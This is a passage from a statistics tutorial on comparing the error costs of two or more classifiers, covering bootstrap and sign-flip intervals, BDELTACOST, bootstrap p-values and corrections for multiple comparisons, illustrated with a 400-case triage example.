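$$\left(\bar d-t^*_{0.975}\,SE,\ \ \bar d-t^*_{0.025}\,SE\right)$$

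In the triage data, the quantiles are about −2.3 and 1.76, so the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.43. It extends 0.17 below the mean and 0.22 above, compared with 0.18 and 0.19 for the percentile interval.

Some software also offers a "basic" or reverse percentile interval, which is the percentile interval reflected around the observed mean. For skewed data, it extends farther on the wrong side of the mean, and Hesterberg advises against using it. In the triage example, it would run from 0.02 to 0.39.

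With 400 cases, the limits of these intervals differ by two or three hundredths, which does not change the conclusion that B had the lower mean cost. The choice of interval matters more when there are few costly errors.

### Separate intervals for each system

In the triage data, the interval for the difference in mean cost excludes zero, even though the two systems' separate intervals overlap over most of their length. A's mean cost is 0.9375, with a 95% interval of 0.67 to 1.20, and B's is 0.725, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.95. Published comparisons often show one interval per system, and readers who check whether those intervals overlap can miss a difference like this one.

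The separate intervals are disjoint only if the gap between the means exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 0.49. Even for independent samples, a gap of 0.35 would be enough to show a difference, because the errors of the two means partly cancel. Accounting for the pairing, which the separate intervals ignore, lowers the required gap to 0.19. Overlap is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equal. *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* (2025) constructs special intervals for which checking the overlap is a valid test, but ordinary 95% intervals do not have this property.

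*Cold Case* (2019), a study of the MNIST set of handwritten digits, puts the benefit of pairing much higher. For classifiers with error rates near 1% on 10,000 digits, it reports a detectable gap of 0.04 percentage points, about a tenth of the gap at which their error bars would stop overlapping. This is probably too optimistic. A gap of 0.04 points is four digits, and even if one classifier made all of the other's errors plus four more, an exact one-sided test would give p = 0.0625.

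### One expensive error among twelve items

The bootstrap assumes that the items are independent draws from the population of interest. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a network simulation that records a million packet delays in a single run. The run is one experimental unit observed a million times, so resampling individual packets would produce a far too narrow interval. When test items are related, such as cases written from one template, the analyst should resample whole groups rather than individual items.

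The sample must also represent the rare, expensive errors. Suppose that a miss costs 20 and that two systems decide 12 items. The differences are one +20, six −1 and five 0, so the mean is 14/12, or 1.17, in B's favour. The probability that a resample omits the +20 is

$$\left(\frac{11}{12}\right)^{12}\approx 0.352$$

The mean of a resample is negative (or, very rarely, zero) if the +20 is left out, and always positive if it is included, because the other 11 draws can subtract at most 11. So which system a resample favours depends entirely on whether that one item was drawn, and about 35% of resamples favour A.

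The percentile interval, about −0.75 to 4.7, rightly includes zero, but its upper limit is hard to justify. With one +20 in 12 items, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true rate of such differences is 0.2% to 38%. If the other differences keep their average of −0.55, the true mean could be between −0.5 and 7.4. The studentised interval runs from about −1 to 26, although no single difference can exceed 20. Its upper limit is so high because resamples without the +20 have a tiny standard error, which takes t* below −10. That limit is useless as an estimate, but it does show that 12 items are too few to tell which system has the lower mean cost.

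If a sample contains k cases of some error, the fraction of resamples that contain none of them is about e⁻ᵏ, which is 37% for one case, 14% for two and under 1% for five. In the triage data, about 14% of resamples include neither of the two urgent cases that only B missed.

If the sample contains no costly errors, the bootstrap interval doesn't reflect the possibility of one. When every sampled difference is −1, as could happen in the earlier threshold example, the interval collapses to the single point −1. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) describes the same collapse to [0, 0] when every sampled difference is zero, which also affects the ordinary t interval. Methods that use the largest possible difference avoid this collapse. One of these, the empirical Bernstein interval, combines the observed variance with a term for the range. But for the triage data, it runs from about −0.6 to 1.0, over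 four times as wide as the percentile interval.

### BDELTACOST and the exact bootstrap

In *Bootstrap Methods for the Cost-Sensitive Evaluation of Classifiers*, Margineantu and Dietterich (2000) designed a bootstrap for the difference in expected cost between two classifiers. Their procedure, BDELTACOST, first sorts the items into a three-way table by the correct answer, the first classifier's answer and the second classifier's answer. With two possible answers, the table has eight cells. A matching table gives the cost difference for each cell.

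BDELTACOST draws new tables of n cases, using the observed share of items in each cell as its probability. For each table, it multiplies the counts by the cost differences and divides by n to get a mean cost difference. The middle 95% of these means is the confidence interval, and the analyst declares a difference if it excludes zero. Because all items in a cell have the same costs, the procedure is equivalent to the paired percentile bootstrap. The resampled tables do not depend on the costs, so the analyst can draw them once and reuse them to find the interval for a miss cost of 5, 10 or 20.

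An empty cell would have probability zero in every resample, even if that combination of errors is merely rare. Margineantu and Dietterich therefore used a Laplace correction, which adds a small constant to each cell count before resampling. The correction also stabilizes the estimates for cells with only one or two items.

For the triage data, adding one case to each of the eight cells changes the percentile interval from 0.035–0.405 to about 0.02–0.41. The lower limit moves more because the added cases favour neither system and pull the mean towards zero. With 12 items, the eight added cases would make up 40% of the table, and the result would depend heavily on the constant. The correction prevents the interval from collapsing but adds no information about how often the rare error occurs.

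Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, proposes a similar remedy for measures such as recall, the share of positive cases that a classifier finds. The analyst adds one artificial success and one artificial failure before resampling. For F1, which combines recall with precision, the analyst adds one artificial case to each of the four cells of the table of correct and incorrect decisions.

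Random resampling is not strictly necessary. Dugas and Gadoury (2008), in *Pointwise Exact Bootstrap Distributions of Cost Curves*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, derived the distribution that the bootstrap would approach with infinitely many resamples. They expressed cost as a fraction of its maximum. In ordinary cost units, their variance for the mean difference simplifies to

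$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\sum d_i^2-\frac{\left(\sum d_i\right)^2}{n}\right)=\frac{1445-85^2/400}{400^2}=0.00892$$

The square root of this variance is 0.094, the same standard error as before. Dugas and Gadoury then fitted a normal curve with this mean and variance, which makes the calculation fast but discards the skewness. For the triage data, the curve gives the textbook interval of 0.027 to 0.398. To keep the skewness, an analyst can use whole-number costs and track the probability of each total, as in the exact sign-flip calculation.

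They also distinguished two ways of resampling. *Full sampling* draws from all items together, so the proportion of urgent cases varies between resamples. It suits an evaluator who is unsure of the mix of cases in deployment. *Stratified sampling* draws urgent and non-urgent cases separately and keeps their numbers fixed, which suits an evaluator who wants the cost for a given mix. If 100 of the 400 triage cases were urgent, fixing the mix would reduce the standard error only from 0.094 to 0.092. In their simulations, coverage was unreliable at extreme costs or class proportions, where the estimated variance could be zero.

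### Bootstrap p-values

The resampled means can also produce a p-value. The direct method is to calculate the share of resampled means on the other side of zero from the observed mean. In the triage data, this share is about 0.009, and doubling it gives a two-sided p-value of 0.018. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* reports the share without doubling it, as a one-sided p-value in the direction of the observed effect. Because that direction depends on the data, the reported figure is half what it should be for an evaluator who would have reported a difference either way.

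A p-value is a probability under the null hypothesis, but the direct method resamples from a population whose mean is 0.2125 rather than zero. The *null-shifted* bootstrap first subtracts the observed mean from every difference, so that the resampled population has mean zero, and then counts how often a resampled mean is at least as far from zero as 0.2125. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers this method alongside the sign-flip test.

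| Method | 400 triage cases | 12 items with one +20 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip test | 0.025 | 1.00 |
| Direct bootstrap, doubled | 0.018 | 0.70 |
| Null-shifted bootstrap | 0.025 | 0.62 |

The sign-flip p-value for the 12 items is 1 because the +20 difference is larger than all the others combined. Whatever the signs, the total is at least 14 away from zero, so every sign pattern is at least as extreme as the observed one.

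The methods give different results because they simulate different repetitions of the study. The sign-flip test keeps the size of every difference and randomises its direction, so each expensive error appears once in every repetition. The bootstrap keeps the direction and lets the number of expensive errors vary. The direct method also retains the skewness of the data, which makes means far below the centre rarer than means far above it. In the null-shifted version, a two-sided count adds both tails, so the effects of skewness almost cancel in the triage data.

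Hesterberg advises against shifting because it is inaccurate for skewed populations and can create impossible data. In the triage example, shifting turns every tie into a difference of −0.2125, which is impossible under the cost table. *Bootstrap tilting* keeps the observed values and changes their probabilities until the mean is zero. For the triage data, one version roughly halves the weight of the 12 cases that only A missed and doubles the weight of the 2 that only B missed.

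In very small samples, a bootstrap interval and a sign-flip test can disagree about whether a difference is significant. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, trained pairs of image and text classifiers from the same three random seeds and analysed the three differences in accuracy, so the units were training runs rather than test items. For one modified text classifier, the mean gain was 1.03 percentage points and the BCa interval of 0.76 to 1.20 excluded zero, but the sign-flip p-value was 0.24.

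With only three paired differences, the bootstrap interval is less reliable than the paired significance test. A resampled mean always falls within the range of the observed differences, so if all three are positive, the entire interval is positive too. Under the null hypothesis that the differences are symmetric about zero, all three share a sign a quarter of the time. An evaluator who relied on the interval alone would therefore declare a difference in at least 25% of such studies where none exists.

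Du's rule declares a gain only when the confidence interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. With three pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.25, so the rule could not have declared a gain of any size. The reported p-value of 0.24 is slightly lower because the sign patterns were sampled at random. Du presents the failure to declare a gain as desirable caution and expects the rule to detect moderate effects with five or more pairs, but the sign-flip test needs at least six to produce a p-value below 0.05.

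### Inverting the sign-flip test

Building the interval from the values that the sign-flip test does not reject avoids contradictions between the interval and the test. To check whether the true mean difference could be x, the analyst subtracts x from every difference and applies the test to the results. Bisection can find the limits of the interval. *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models* (2026) uses this method, repeatedly halving the step between candidate values.

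For the triage data, the result is about 0.03 to 0.40, nearly the same as the textbook interval. For the 12 items, it is −0.8 to 4.75, which is close to the percentile interval, and its upper end is just as doubtful.

Zinovev (2026), in *Confidence Regions for a Mean from Sign-Flipped Residuals*, shows that permutation tests can provide confidence intervals if the differences are symmetric around their true mean, although Hesterberg lists such intervals among the things these tests cannot provide. Under symmetry, the interval has at least 95% coverage for any number of items. But symmetry is usually not an acceptable assumption when costs are unequal. With costs of 0, 1 and 10, the possible differences are −10, −1, 0, 1 and 10, and a distribution that includes all five can be symmetric only around zero. If B saves 0.2 per case, the exact guarantee does not apply, and the interval relies on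 the same large-sample argument as the other intervals.

The interval is unbounded when there are too few items. If a candidate value x is far above every observed difference, subtracting it makes all n results negative. This is the most extreme pattern possible, and its p-value is 2¹⁻ⁿ. With five items the p-value is 0.0625, which is above 0.05, so the test cannot reject x however far it lies above or below the observed differences, and the 95% interval is the whole number line. With six items, the interval runs from the smallest difference to the largest.

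Tied items count towards n here, because subtracting x makes their differences non-zero. If B avoids five of A's misses and the systems tie on the other 395 items, the test cannot reject zero at the 5% level, but the interval is finite.

No cleverer method of this kind would help. Zinovev proves that when the permitted error rate is below 2¹⁻ⁿ, no interval with finite limits can be valid for every symmetric distribution and also shift with the data when a constant is added to every difference. Without the symmetry assumption, Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that any interval valid for every distribution with a finite mean must have infinite expected length. This second result does not apply to cost tables because they limit how large a difference can be, which is also why the empirical Bernstein interval can work.

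A common shortcut is to subtract the observed mean once and flip the signs of the residuals, which removes the need to search over x. It always gives a finite interval, but one that is too short in small samples. For 10 normally distributed observations, Zinovev calculates that it misses the true mean 10.4% of the time instead of 5%. The proposed repair uses, for each sign pattern ε,

$$r(\varepsilon)=\frac{\left|\frac1n\sum\varepsilon_i(d_i-\bar d)\right|}{1-|\bar\varepsilon|}$$

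where ε̄ is the average of the signs. A high quantile of these ratios gives the half-width of the interval. This restores the guarantee under symmetry, and for continuous data with 400 items it adds only about 4% to the width.

### Cost units and margins that matter

An interval in cost units helps an evaluator judge whether the difference is large enough to act on. One unit in the triage table is the cost of a false alarm. Over 1,000 similar cases, the percentile interval means that B would save the equivalent of 35 to 405 false alarms, or about 4 to 40 missed emergencies. A clinic manager can compare these figures with the price of switching.

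Suppose that switching to B costs 0.1 per case. The estimated saving of 0.2125 is larger than that, but the interval extends down to 0.035. The data therefore show that B's errors cost less per case, but not that the saving exceeds the cost of switching. If the estimate and the variance stayed the same, raising the lower limit above 0.1 would take nearly 1,100 cases.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of automated decision models, also uses intervals to test for non-inferiority and equivalence. A new system is *non-inferior* to the old one if its mean cost exceeds the old one's by less than a margin ε. The test requires the upper limit of the 95% interval for the new system's mean cost minus the old one's to be below ε. Two systems are *equivalent* if their mean costs differ by less than ε. This test requires the 90% interval for the difference to lie entirely between −ε and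 ε, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

The 90% interval for the triage data is about 0.06 to 0.37. With a margin of 0.5, A and B are equivalent, even though their difference is significant under the sign-flip test. Both results can hold because the difference is probably real but too small to matter to anyone who accepts that margin.

The opposite mistake is to read a large p-value as evidence of equality. The accuracy comparison gave p = 0.60, but its 95% interval runs from 5 percentage points in A's favour to 2.5 in B's. An evaluator who cares about a 2-point gap cannot conclude from this that the systems are equally accurate.

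These conclusions depend on the margin, which should be based on the consequences of the decision. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* bases its margin of 2 percentage points on the smallest difference that 2,000 items can detect. That is a sensible way to check whether a study is large enough, but a difference can matter even when the test set is too small to detect it. As with the cost table, evaluators should fix the margin before seeing the results.

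Reporting the interval also lets readers apply their own margins. For language model evaluations, Miller recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. For cost comparisons, the split of the discordant items is just as useful. A reader can use the counts 12, 2, 15 and 30 and the total of 400 to recompute every interval above for the triage cost difference, whatever the cost of a miss.

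## Corrections for comparing several systems

The sign-flip p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap interval of 0.035 to 0.405 both assume that A against B was the only comparison. Evaluators often run several systems on the same items, and each extra comparison is another chance to get a small p-value by luck. Corrections for multiple comparisons compensate by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison, so they also miss more real differences.

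### Six comparisons among four systems

Suppose that two more systems, C and D, decide the same 400 triage cases. Each of k systems has k − 1 possible opponents, and counting them all counts every pair twice, so there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. Four systems make 6 comparisons and ten systems make 45. Let the six sign-flip tests give these p-values:

| Comparison | Lower mean cost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
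| C and D | D | 0.004 |
| A and D | D | 0.009 |
| A and B | B | 0.025 |
| B and C | B | 0.031 |
| B and D | D | 0.045 |
| A and C | A | 0.60 |

Five of the six p-values are below 0.05. If all six null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, each test would avoid a false rejection with probability 0.95, so the chance of at least one false rejection would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. For the 45 comparisons among ten systems, it would be 90%.

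Comparisons on the same items are not independent, because chance variation in A's results affects both A–B and A–C. If the four systems' costs have equal variances and equal correlations, two comparisons that share a system have a correlation of ½ in absolute value, and two that share none have a correlation of zero. In large samples, the chance of at least one false rejection is then about 20%. This chance cannot exceed 6 × 5% = 30% under any form of dependence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). Several of the corrections below rely on this inequality.

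A *family* is the set of tests that one correction treats together. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of rejections that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no rejections. The FDR never exceeds the FWER, and the two are equal when every null hypothesis is true, because every rejection is then false.

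Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, distinguishes weak control of the FWER, which holds only when all the null hypotheses are true, from strong control, which holds no matter which are true. Fisher's "least significant difference" procedure has only weak control. It first tests whether all the systems are equal and, if that test rejects, compares every pair without correction. If system D differs greatly from A, B and C, which are equally good, the first test almost always rejects, and the chance of a false rejection among A, B and C is then about 12%. An evaluator who wants to know which systems differ needs strong control.

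### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni method rejects a null hypothesis when its p-value is at most α/m, where m is the number of tests and α is the permitted error rate. The chance of any false rejection is then at most m × α/m = α, by Boole's inequality. This requires only that each p-value is valid by itself. For six tests at 5%, the threshold is 0.0083, so Bonferroni rejects only the null hypothesis for C–D. The p-value for A–D is 0.009, slightly above the threshold.

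Holm's method, from 1979, makes the same guarantee and rejects at least as much:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and reject only the hypotheses before it.

In the example, 0.004 is below 0.0083 and 0.009 is below 0.05/5 = 0.01, but 0.025 is above 0.05/4 = 0.0125. Holm's procedure therefore rejects two hypotheses and stops.

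Hemerik's proof shows why the later, looser thresholds in Holm's method do not raise the probability of a false rejection above α. Let N of the m null hypotheses be true. By Boole's inequality, the probability that any of their p-values is α/N or less is at most α. Now suppose all N of these p-values exceed α/N. When Holm's method first reaches a true null, it has rejected only false ones, so it has rejected at most m − N hypotheses. At least N remain, so the current threshold is at most α/N. The true null's p-value is above this threshold, and the procedure stops without a false rejection.

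An *adjusted p-value* is the smallest α at which a method would still reject the hypothesis. Bonferroni multiplies every p-value by m and caps the result at 1. Holm multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, then raises any result smaller than the one before it to match. For A–B, Holm gives 4 × 0.025 = 0.10. For B–C, it gives 3 × 0.031 = 0.093, which is raised to 0.10. Hemerik points out that an adjusted p-value has no meaning apart from the rest of the family, because it can depend on the other p-values.

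Holm's method needs no more assumptions than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni for testing. Two refinements, by Hochberg and Hommel, can reject slightly more hypotheses than Holm but need a mild condition on the dependence between tests. In the example, they reject the same two hypotheses. *Permutation-based multiple testing corrections for p-values and confidence intervals* (2021) reports that all three methods performed very similarly in earlier comparisons.

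### Controlling the false discovery rate

The Benjamini–Hochberg method (1995) permits some false rejections as long as they are, on average, a small share of all rejections. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most iα/m, and rejects the hypotheses with the i smallest p-values. The thresholds for the six tests are 0.0083, 0.0167, 0.025, 0.0333, 0.0417 and 0.05. The fifth p-value, 0.045, is above 0.0417, but the fourth, 0.031, is below 0.0333, so the method rejects four hypotheses.

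Rejecting every hypothesis with a p-value of t or less produces at most mt false rejections on average, even if all m null hypotheses are true. At t = 0.031 that bound is 0.186, and there are four rejections, so the estimated share of false rejections is 0.186/4, or 4.7%. The method in effect uses the largest cut-off that keeps this estimate at or below α.

Hemerik gives the conditions for the guarantee. If the p-values of the true nulls are uniform and independent of one another and of the rest, the FDR is exactly α times the proportion of null hypotheses that are true. The FDR is at most that value if the p-values satisfy *positive regression dependence*, meaning roughly that a low p-value for a true null never makes the other p-values tend to be higher. Comparisons between systems can break this condition. If B scores high by chance, the difference A–B falls and B–C rises. With equal variances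 and correlations, these differences have a correlation of −½, and their one-sided p-values tend to move in opposite directions. Hemerik adds that the method often controls the FDR in practice, especially with two-sided p-values.

Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 version is valid under any dependence among the tests. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.45 for six tests. The thresholds then run from 0.0034 to 0.0204, and none of the six p-values is small enough to meet its threshold.

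| Comparison | Raw p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.059 |
| A and D | 0.009 | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.066 |
| A and B | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| B and C | 0.031 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| B and D | 0.045 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.054 | 0.13 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
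| Rejected at 5% | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Any method that controls the FWER also controls the FDR, so Holm's method is a valid alternative to Benjamini–Yekutieli under any dependence. For a handful of comparisons, Holm's method will often reject more. Benjamini–Yekutieli can reject nothing even when Bonferroni, which limits a stricter kind of error, rejects one hypothesis. Benjamini–Yekutieli does better when many p-values are small and similar. For example, with six p-values of 0.02, it would reject all six hypotheses, while Holm's method would reject none.

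FDR control also has a weakness that matters for leaderboards, because adding a poor system can make a difference between two others significant. Suppose a fifth system, E, loses to the other four with tiny p-values. The family now has ten tests, and the original six p-values take ranks 5 to 10. The threshold for rank 9 is 9 × 0.05/10 = 0.045, which is exactly the p-value for B–D, so Benjamini–Hochberg now rejects all of the original comparisons except A–C. The evidence on B and D is unchanged, but the four easy rejections have raised the threshold enough to allow a doubtful one. Holm's method is unaffected here because, after rejecting the four comparisons with E, it tests the other six with the same thresholds as before.

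### Simultaneous intervals

Six separate 95% intervals may all contain their true values in as few as 70% of studies. *Simultaneous* intervals are widened so that all six do so in at least 95% of studies. The Bonferroni method gives each interval 99.2% coverage (1 − 0.05/6) by extending it 2.64 standard errors either side of the mean instead of 1.96. The A–B interval becomes about −0.04 to 0.46, compared with 0.03 to 0.40 without the correction. The wider interval includes zero, consistent with the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value of 0.15.

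With the percentile bootstrap, the limits would be the 0.4th and 99.6th percentiles of the resampled means. Only about 42 of 10,000 resamples lie beyond each limit, so an analyst needs many more resamples than for a single interval.

Most other corrections have no matching intervals. Holm's method rejects equality for A–D (adjusted p = 0.045), but the Bonferroni interval for that comparison includes zero. An evaluator who reports both will have to explain the mismatch. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes *evalstats*, a Python package that gives priority to intervals. The package widens the pairwise intervals for simultaneous coverage and groups the systems into rank bands that mark statistical ties.

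### One set of sign flips for every comparison

Arawjo lists Bonferroni among the common but unsuitable choices for comparing systems, on the ground that comparisons with shared items are strongly dependent. In the extreme case of two identical tests, Bonferroni would halve the threshold for nothing. Westfall and Young's *maxT* method, from 1993, measures the dependence from the data instead of allowing for the worst case. With sign flips, it has four steps:

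1. Draw a random sign for each item and apply it to all six cost differences on that item.
2. For each comparison, add up the flipped differences, divide by the square root of the sum of their squares and drop the sign of the result.
3. Keep only the largest of the six results.
4. Repeat many times. The adjusted p-value of a comparison is the share of these maxima that are at least as large as its own observed statistic, with the observed pattern counted as one of the draws.

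Dividing in step 2 puts the comparisons on a common scale, so the noisiest one does not always supply the maximum. A step-down version, which corresponds to Holm's method, rejects the hypotheses whose tests are significant, removes them and recomputes the maxima from the rest.

When every pair of systems is compared, maxT improves on Bonferroni by less than Arawjo's warning might suggest. With equal variances and correlations, and enough items for the normal curve to apply, the largest of six statistics exceeds 2.57 in 5% of studies, while Bonferroni's threshold is 2.64. The adjusted p-value for A–B would be about 0.11 before any step-down, and its simultaneous interval would be −0.03 to 0.46. For ten systems, the two thresholds are 3.16 and 3.26. The gain is larger when many tests nearly duplicate one another. For 4,088 p-values from a study of riboflavin production, Hemerik reports 53 rejections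 with Holm and 74 with maxT.

The shared flips need a stronger form of symmetry than a single test does. Zinovev proves that a threshold from shared flips is valid for any dependence among the comparisons, provided that each item's whole list of differences (measured from their true means) is as likely as its negative. This condition can fail even when the differences between each pair of systems are symmetric. Suppose that A, B and C each miss 10% of urgent cases, independently. A is the only system to miss in 8.1% of these cases and the only one to be right in 0.9%. Reversing the signs of the differences turns the first kind of case into the second, but the first is nine times as common. This asymmetry does little harm in large samples, because the flips reproduce the variances and correlations of the totals, and the totals are close to normal.

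Another approach is to shuffle the four systems' costs within each item. This is exact if all four systems are interchangeable, but it can fail when only some are. For example, if A and B independently miss 10% of urgent cases, while C and D miss none, the squared difference between A's and B's costs averages 18 per urgent case. Shuffling mixes in the costs of C and D, which lowers the average to 9.7 and makes the reference distribution for A–B too narrow.

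Statisticians call the missing property *subset pivotality*, which means that the joint distribution of the p-values for any group of true nulls is the same whether or not the other nulls are true. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) notes that the Westfall–Young method has weak control even without subset pivotality, which is sufficient but not necessary for strong control. Sign flips avoid this particular problem because the test of A–B uses only the differences between A and B.

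### The Romano–Wolf bootstrap

Romano and Wolf's 2005 step-down method uses the same idea with the bootstrap and does not need subset pivotality, according to *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021), a guide for applied economists. The analyst resamples whole items, as in the paired bootstrap, and computes all six mean differences from each resample. The analyst then subtracts the observed mean difference from each resampled one, divides by the standard error and takes the absolute value. The critical value c is the 95th percentile of the largest values from each resample. The method rejects every comparison whose observed mean difference is more than c standard errors from zero, then repeats the calculation with the remaining comparisons until it rejects no more. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes this as building a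 series of simultaneous intervals and rejecting whenever one of them excludes zero.

This method tests the mean null directly, with no symmetry assumption, but its guarantee is only approximate. *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) stresses that it relies heavily on approximating the joint distribution of the test statistics, which is difficult when errors are rare and expensive. If the analyst recomputes the standard error for each resample, resamples that miss those errors can produce enormous values, as in the earlier 12-item example. Because the method keeps the largest value across comparisons, one such comparison raises the critical value for all of them.

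### Logical links between pairs

The null hypotheses for pairs of systems constrain one another. If A and B have equal mean costs, and so do B and C, then A and C must too. With four systems there are six hypotheses. All six are true if all four systems have equal mean costs, three are true if exactly three systems do, and at most two are true otherwise, so the number of true hypotheses can never be four or five.

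Juliet Shaffer used this fact in 1986 to improve Holm's method. After one rejection, Holm divides α by 5, but if that rejection was correct, at most three of the remaining hypotheses can be true. Shaffer's divisors for four systems are therefore 6, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, instead of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the example, the second and third thresholds both rise to 0.0167. The A–B comparison, with a p-value of 0.025, is still not significant, but its adjusted p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.075. With three systems the divisors are 3, 1 and 1, so if the smallest p-value is below 0.0167, the evaluator can test the other two pairs at the full 5%.

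Both Holm's method and maxT are special cases of *closed testing*, which rejects a hypothesis only if it also rejects every combination of hypotheses that includes it. Six unrelated hypotheses have 63 combinations. Hemerik notes that many of these coincide when the hypotheses compare groups, so the six pairwise comparisons among four systems have only 14 distinct combinations. A full closed test is therefore practical for a small set of systems.

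Shaffer's argument holds however the tests depend on one another, but it requires equality to be transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. Equality under the mean null is always transitive. Equality under the symmetry null is transitive for the triage table, where it amounts to equal miss rates and equal false alarm rates, but not for every cost table. For example, suppose the costs of (A, B, C) on three equally likely cases are (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The differences A − B are 1, −1 and 0, and the differences B − C are 1, 0 and −1, so both are symmetric about zero. The differences A − C are 2, −1 and −1, which are not symmetric although their mean is zero.

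### Too few draws or too few items

With M random sign patterns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), and the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Comparing every pair among ten systems takes 45 tests, so with 199 patterns per test, no adjusted p-value can be below 45/200, or 0.225, however large the differences are.

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used 200 permutations for each of 100 tests per language model and applied Benjamini–Hochberg at 5%. Its p-value formula does not add one to the numerator and denominator. If it did, the smallest possible p-value would be 1/201, just under 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg could reject at that value only if at least ten of the 100 tests reached it, and Bonferroni could never reject. Averaged over the models, about 95% of the tests remained significant after the correction, so the small number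 of permutations probably changed little. If there had been only a few isolated effects, it could have hidden all of them.

Because maxT compares each statistic with a single set of maxima, its adjusted p-values can be as small as 1/(M + 1) however many tests there are. An example from Hemerik tests ten hypotheses about fuel economy with data from five cars, which can be permuted in only 120 ways. The smallest unadjusted p-value is 1/60, which Bonferroni multiplies by ten to get 1/6, so neither Bonferroni nor Holm can reject any hypothesis at the 10% level, whereas maxT rejects two.

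More draws cannot make up for too few items. A single sign-flip test needs at least six discordant items, all in the same direction, to reach significance, and a Bonferroni correction for six comparisons raises that minimum to eight. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, had this problem in an experiment on 36 programming tasks, divided by file size into six tiers of six. The smallest possible p-value in a tier is 0.031, and Holm's method across the six tiers raises it to 0.19. Lamberti therefore describes the results for each tier without testing them.

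### Choosing the winner or the cost table afterwards

An evaluator who runs only one test can still have a multiplicity problem. Someone who picks the systems with the lowest and highest of the four mean costs, and tests only that pair, has already compared all six pairs by eye. If ten equally good systems were compared on 400 cases, and every pair had the same standard error as A–B (0.094), the gap between the best and worst mean costs would average about 0.21 by chance alone, nearly the same as the 0.2125 between A and B.

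An evaluator who tests the winner against each of the other systems should correct for all the pairs, not just the k − 1 tests performed, because any system could have been the winner. With four equally good systems and α = 0.05, dividing α by 3 instead of 6 gives about an 8% chance of at least one false rejection. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose the winner on one set of items and test it on another. A single comparison on the new items needs no correction.

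Tran, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Measure First, Then Allocate*, tested the rule of keeping whichever version of a *harness* scores higher. A harness is the software that supplies a language model with prompts and tools. An edit with no real effect scores higher than the existing version half the time, apart from ties. In one set of environments, the rule accepted 43.3% of 1,440 such edits, and 43.6% of the accepted edits failed to replicate.

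Tran and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it passes an exact test on the discordant items. They caution that the error guarantee covers one prespecified comparison, not an open-ended search. In one of their experiments, the developers' search proposed three edits in each of eight rounds. If all 24 edits were useless and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, the search would have a 71% chance of accepting at least one.

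Choosing the cost table after seeing the results is the same kind of selection. An evaluator who tries miss costs of 5, 10 and 20 on the triage data and reports only the smallest p-value, 0.013, should correct for three tests. Bonferroni gives 0.039, but it is too severe here because the same 14 cases dominate all three calculations. Under random signs, the standardised totals have correlations of 0.97 or more. MaxT with shared sign flips gives an exact adjusted p-value of 0.018. The shared flips need no extra assumption here, because swapping the two systems' decisions on a case reverses the sign of its difference under every cost table.

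### What belongs in a family

The A–B comparison has a p-value of 0.025 on its own and a Holm-adjusted p-value of 0.10 among four systems. If the evaluator had tested ten systems, a Bonferroni correction would raise the 0.025 to 1. All three values come from the same 400 pairs of decisions by A and B, and no theorem determines which family of comparisons is the right one to correct for.

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that researchers should not adjust for multiple comparisons at all. His view is worth taking seriously because the choice of which comparisons to group into a family is arbitrary. A laboratory that publishes six comparisons in one report must correct for six, but if it publishes them in six separate reports, it seems to need no correction. It is also not obvious why the evidence against A should weaken because somebody tested C and D too.

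The other objection is that corrections reduce power. Under a normal approximation, if a single test has an 80% chance of detecting some difference, Bonferroni lowers that chance to 56% for six comparisons and 32% for 45. To get back to 80%, the evaluator would need about 54% more items for six comparisons and more than twice as many for 45. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, failing to notice that one system misses more emergencies may be worse than a false claim of difference. *Recent Developments in Inference* partly supports this objection, warning that FWER corrections may be too conservative for experiments with many treatments and outcomes.

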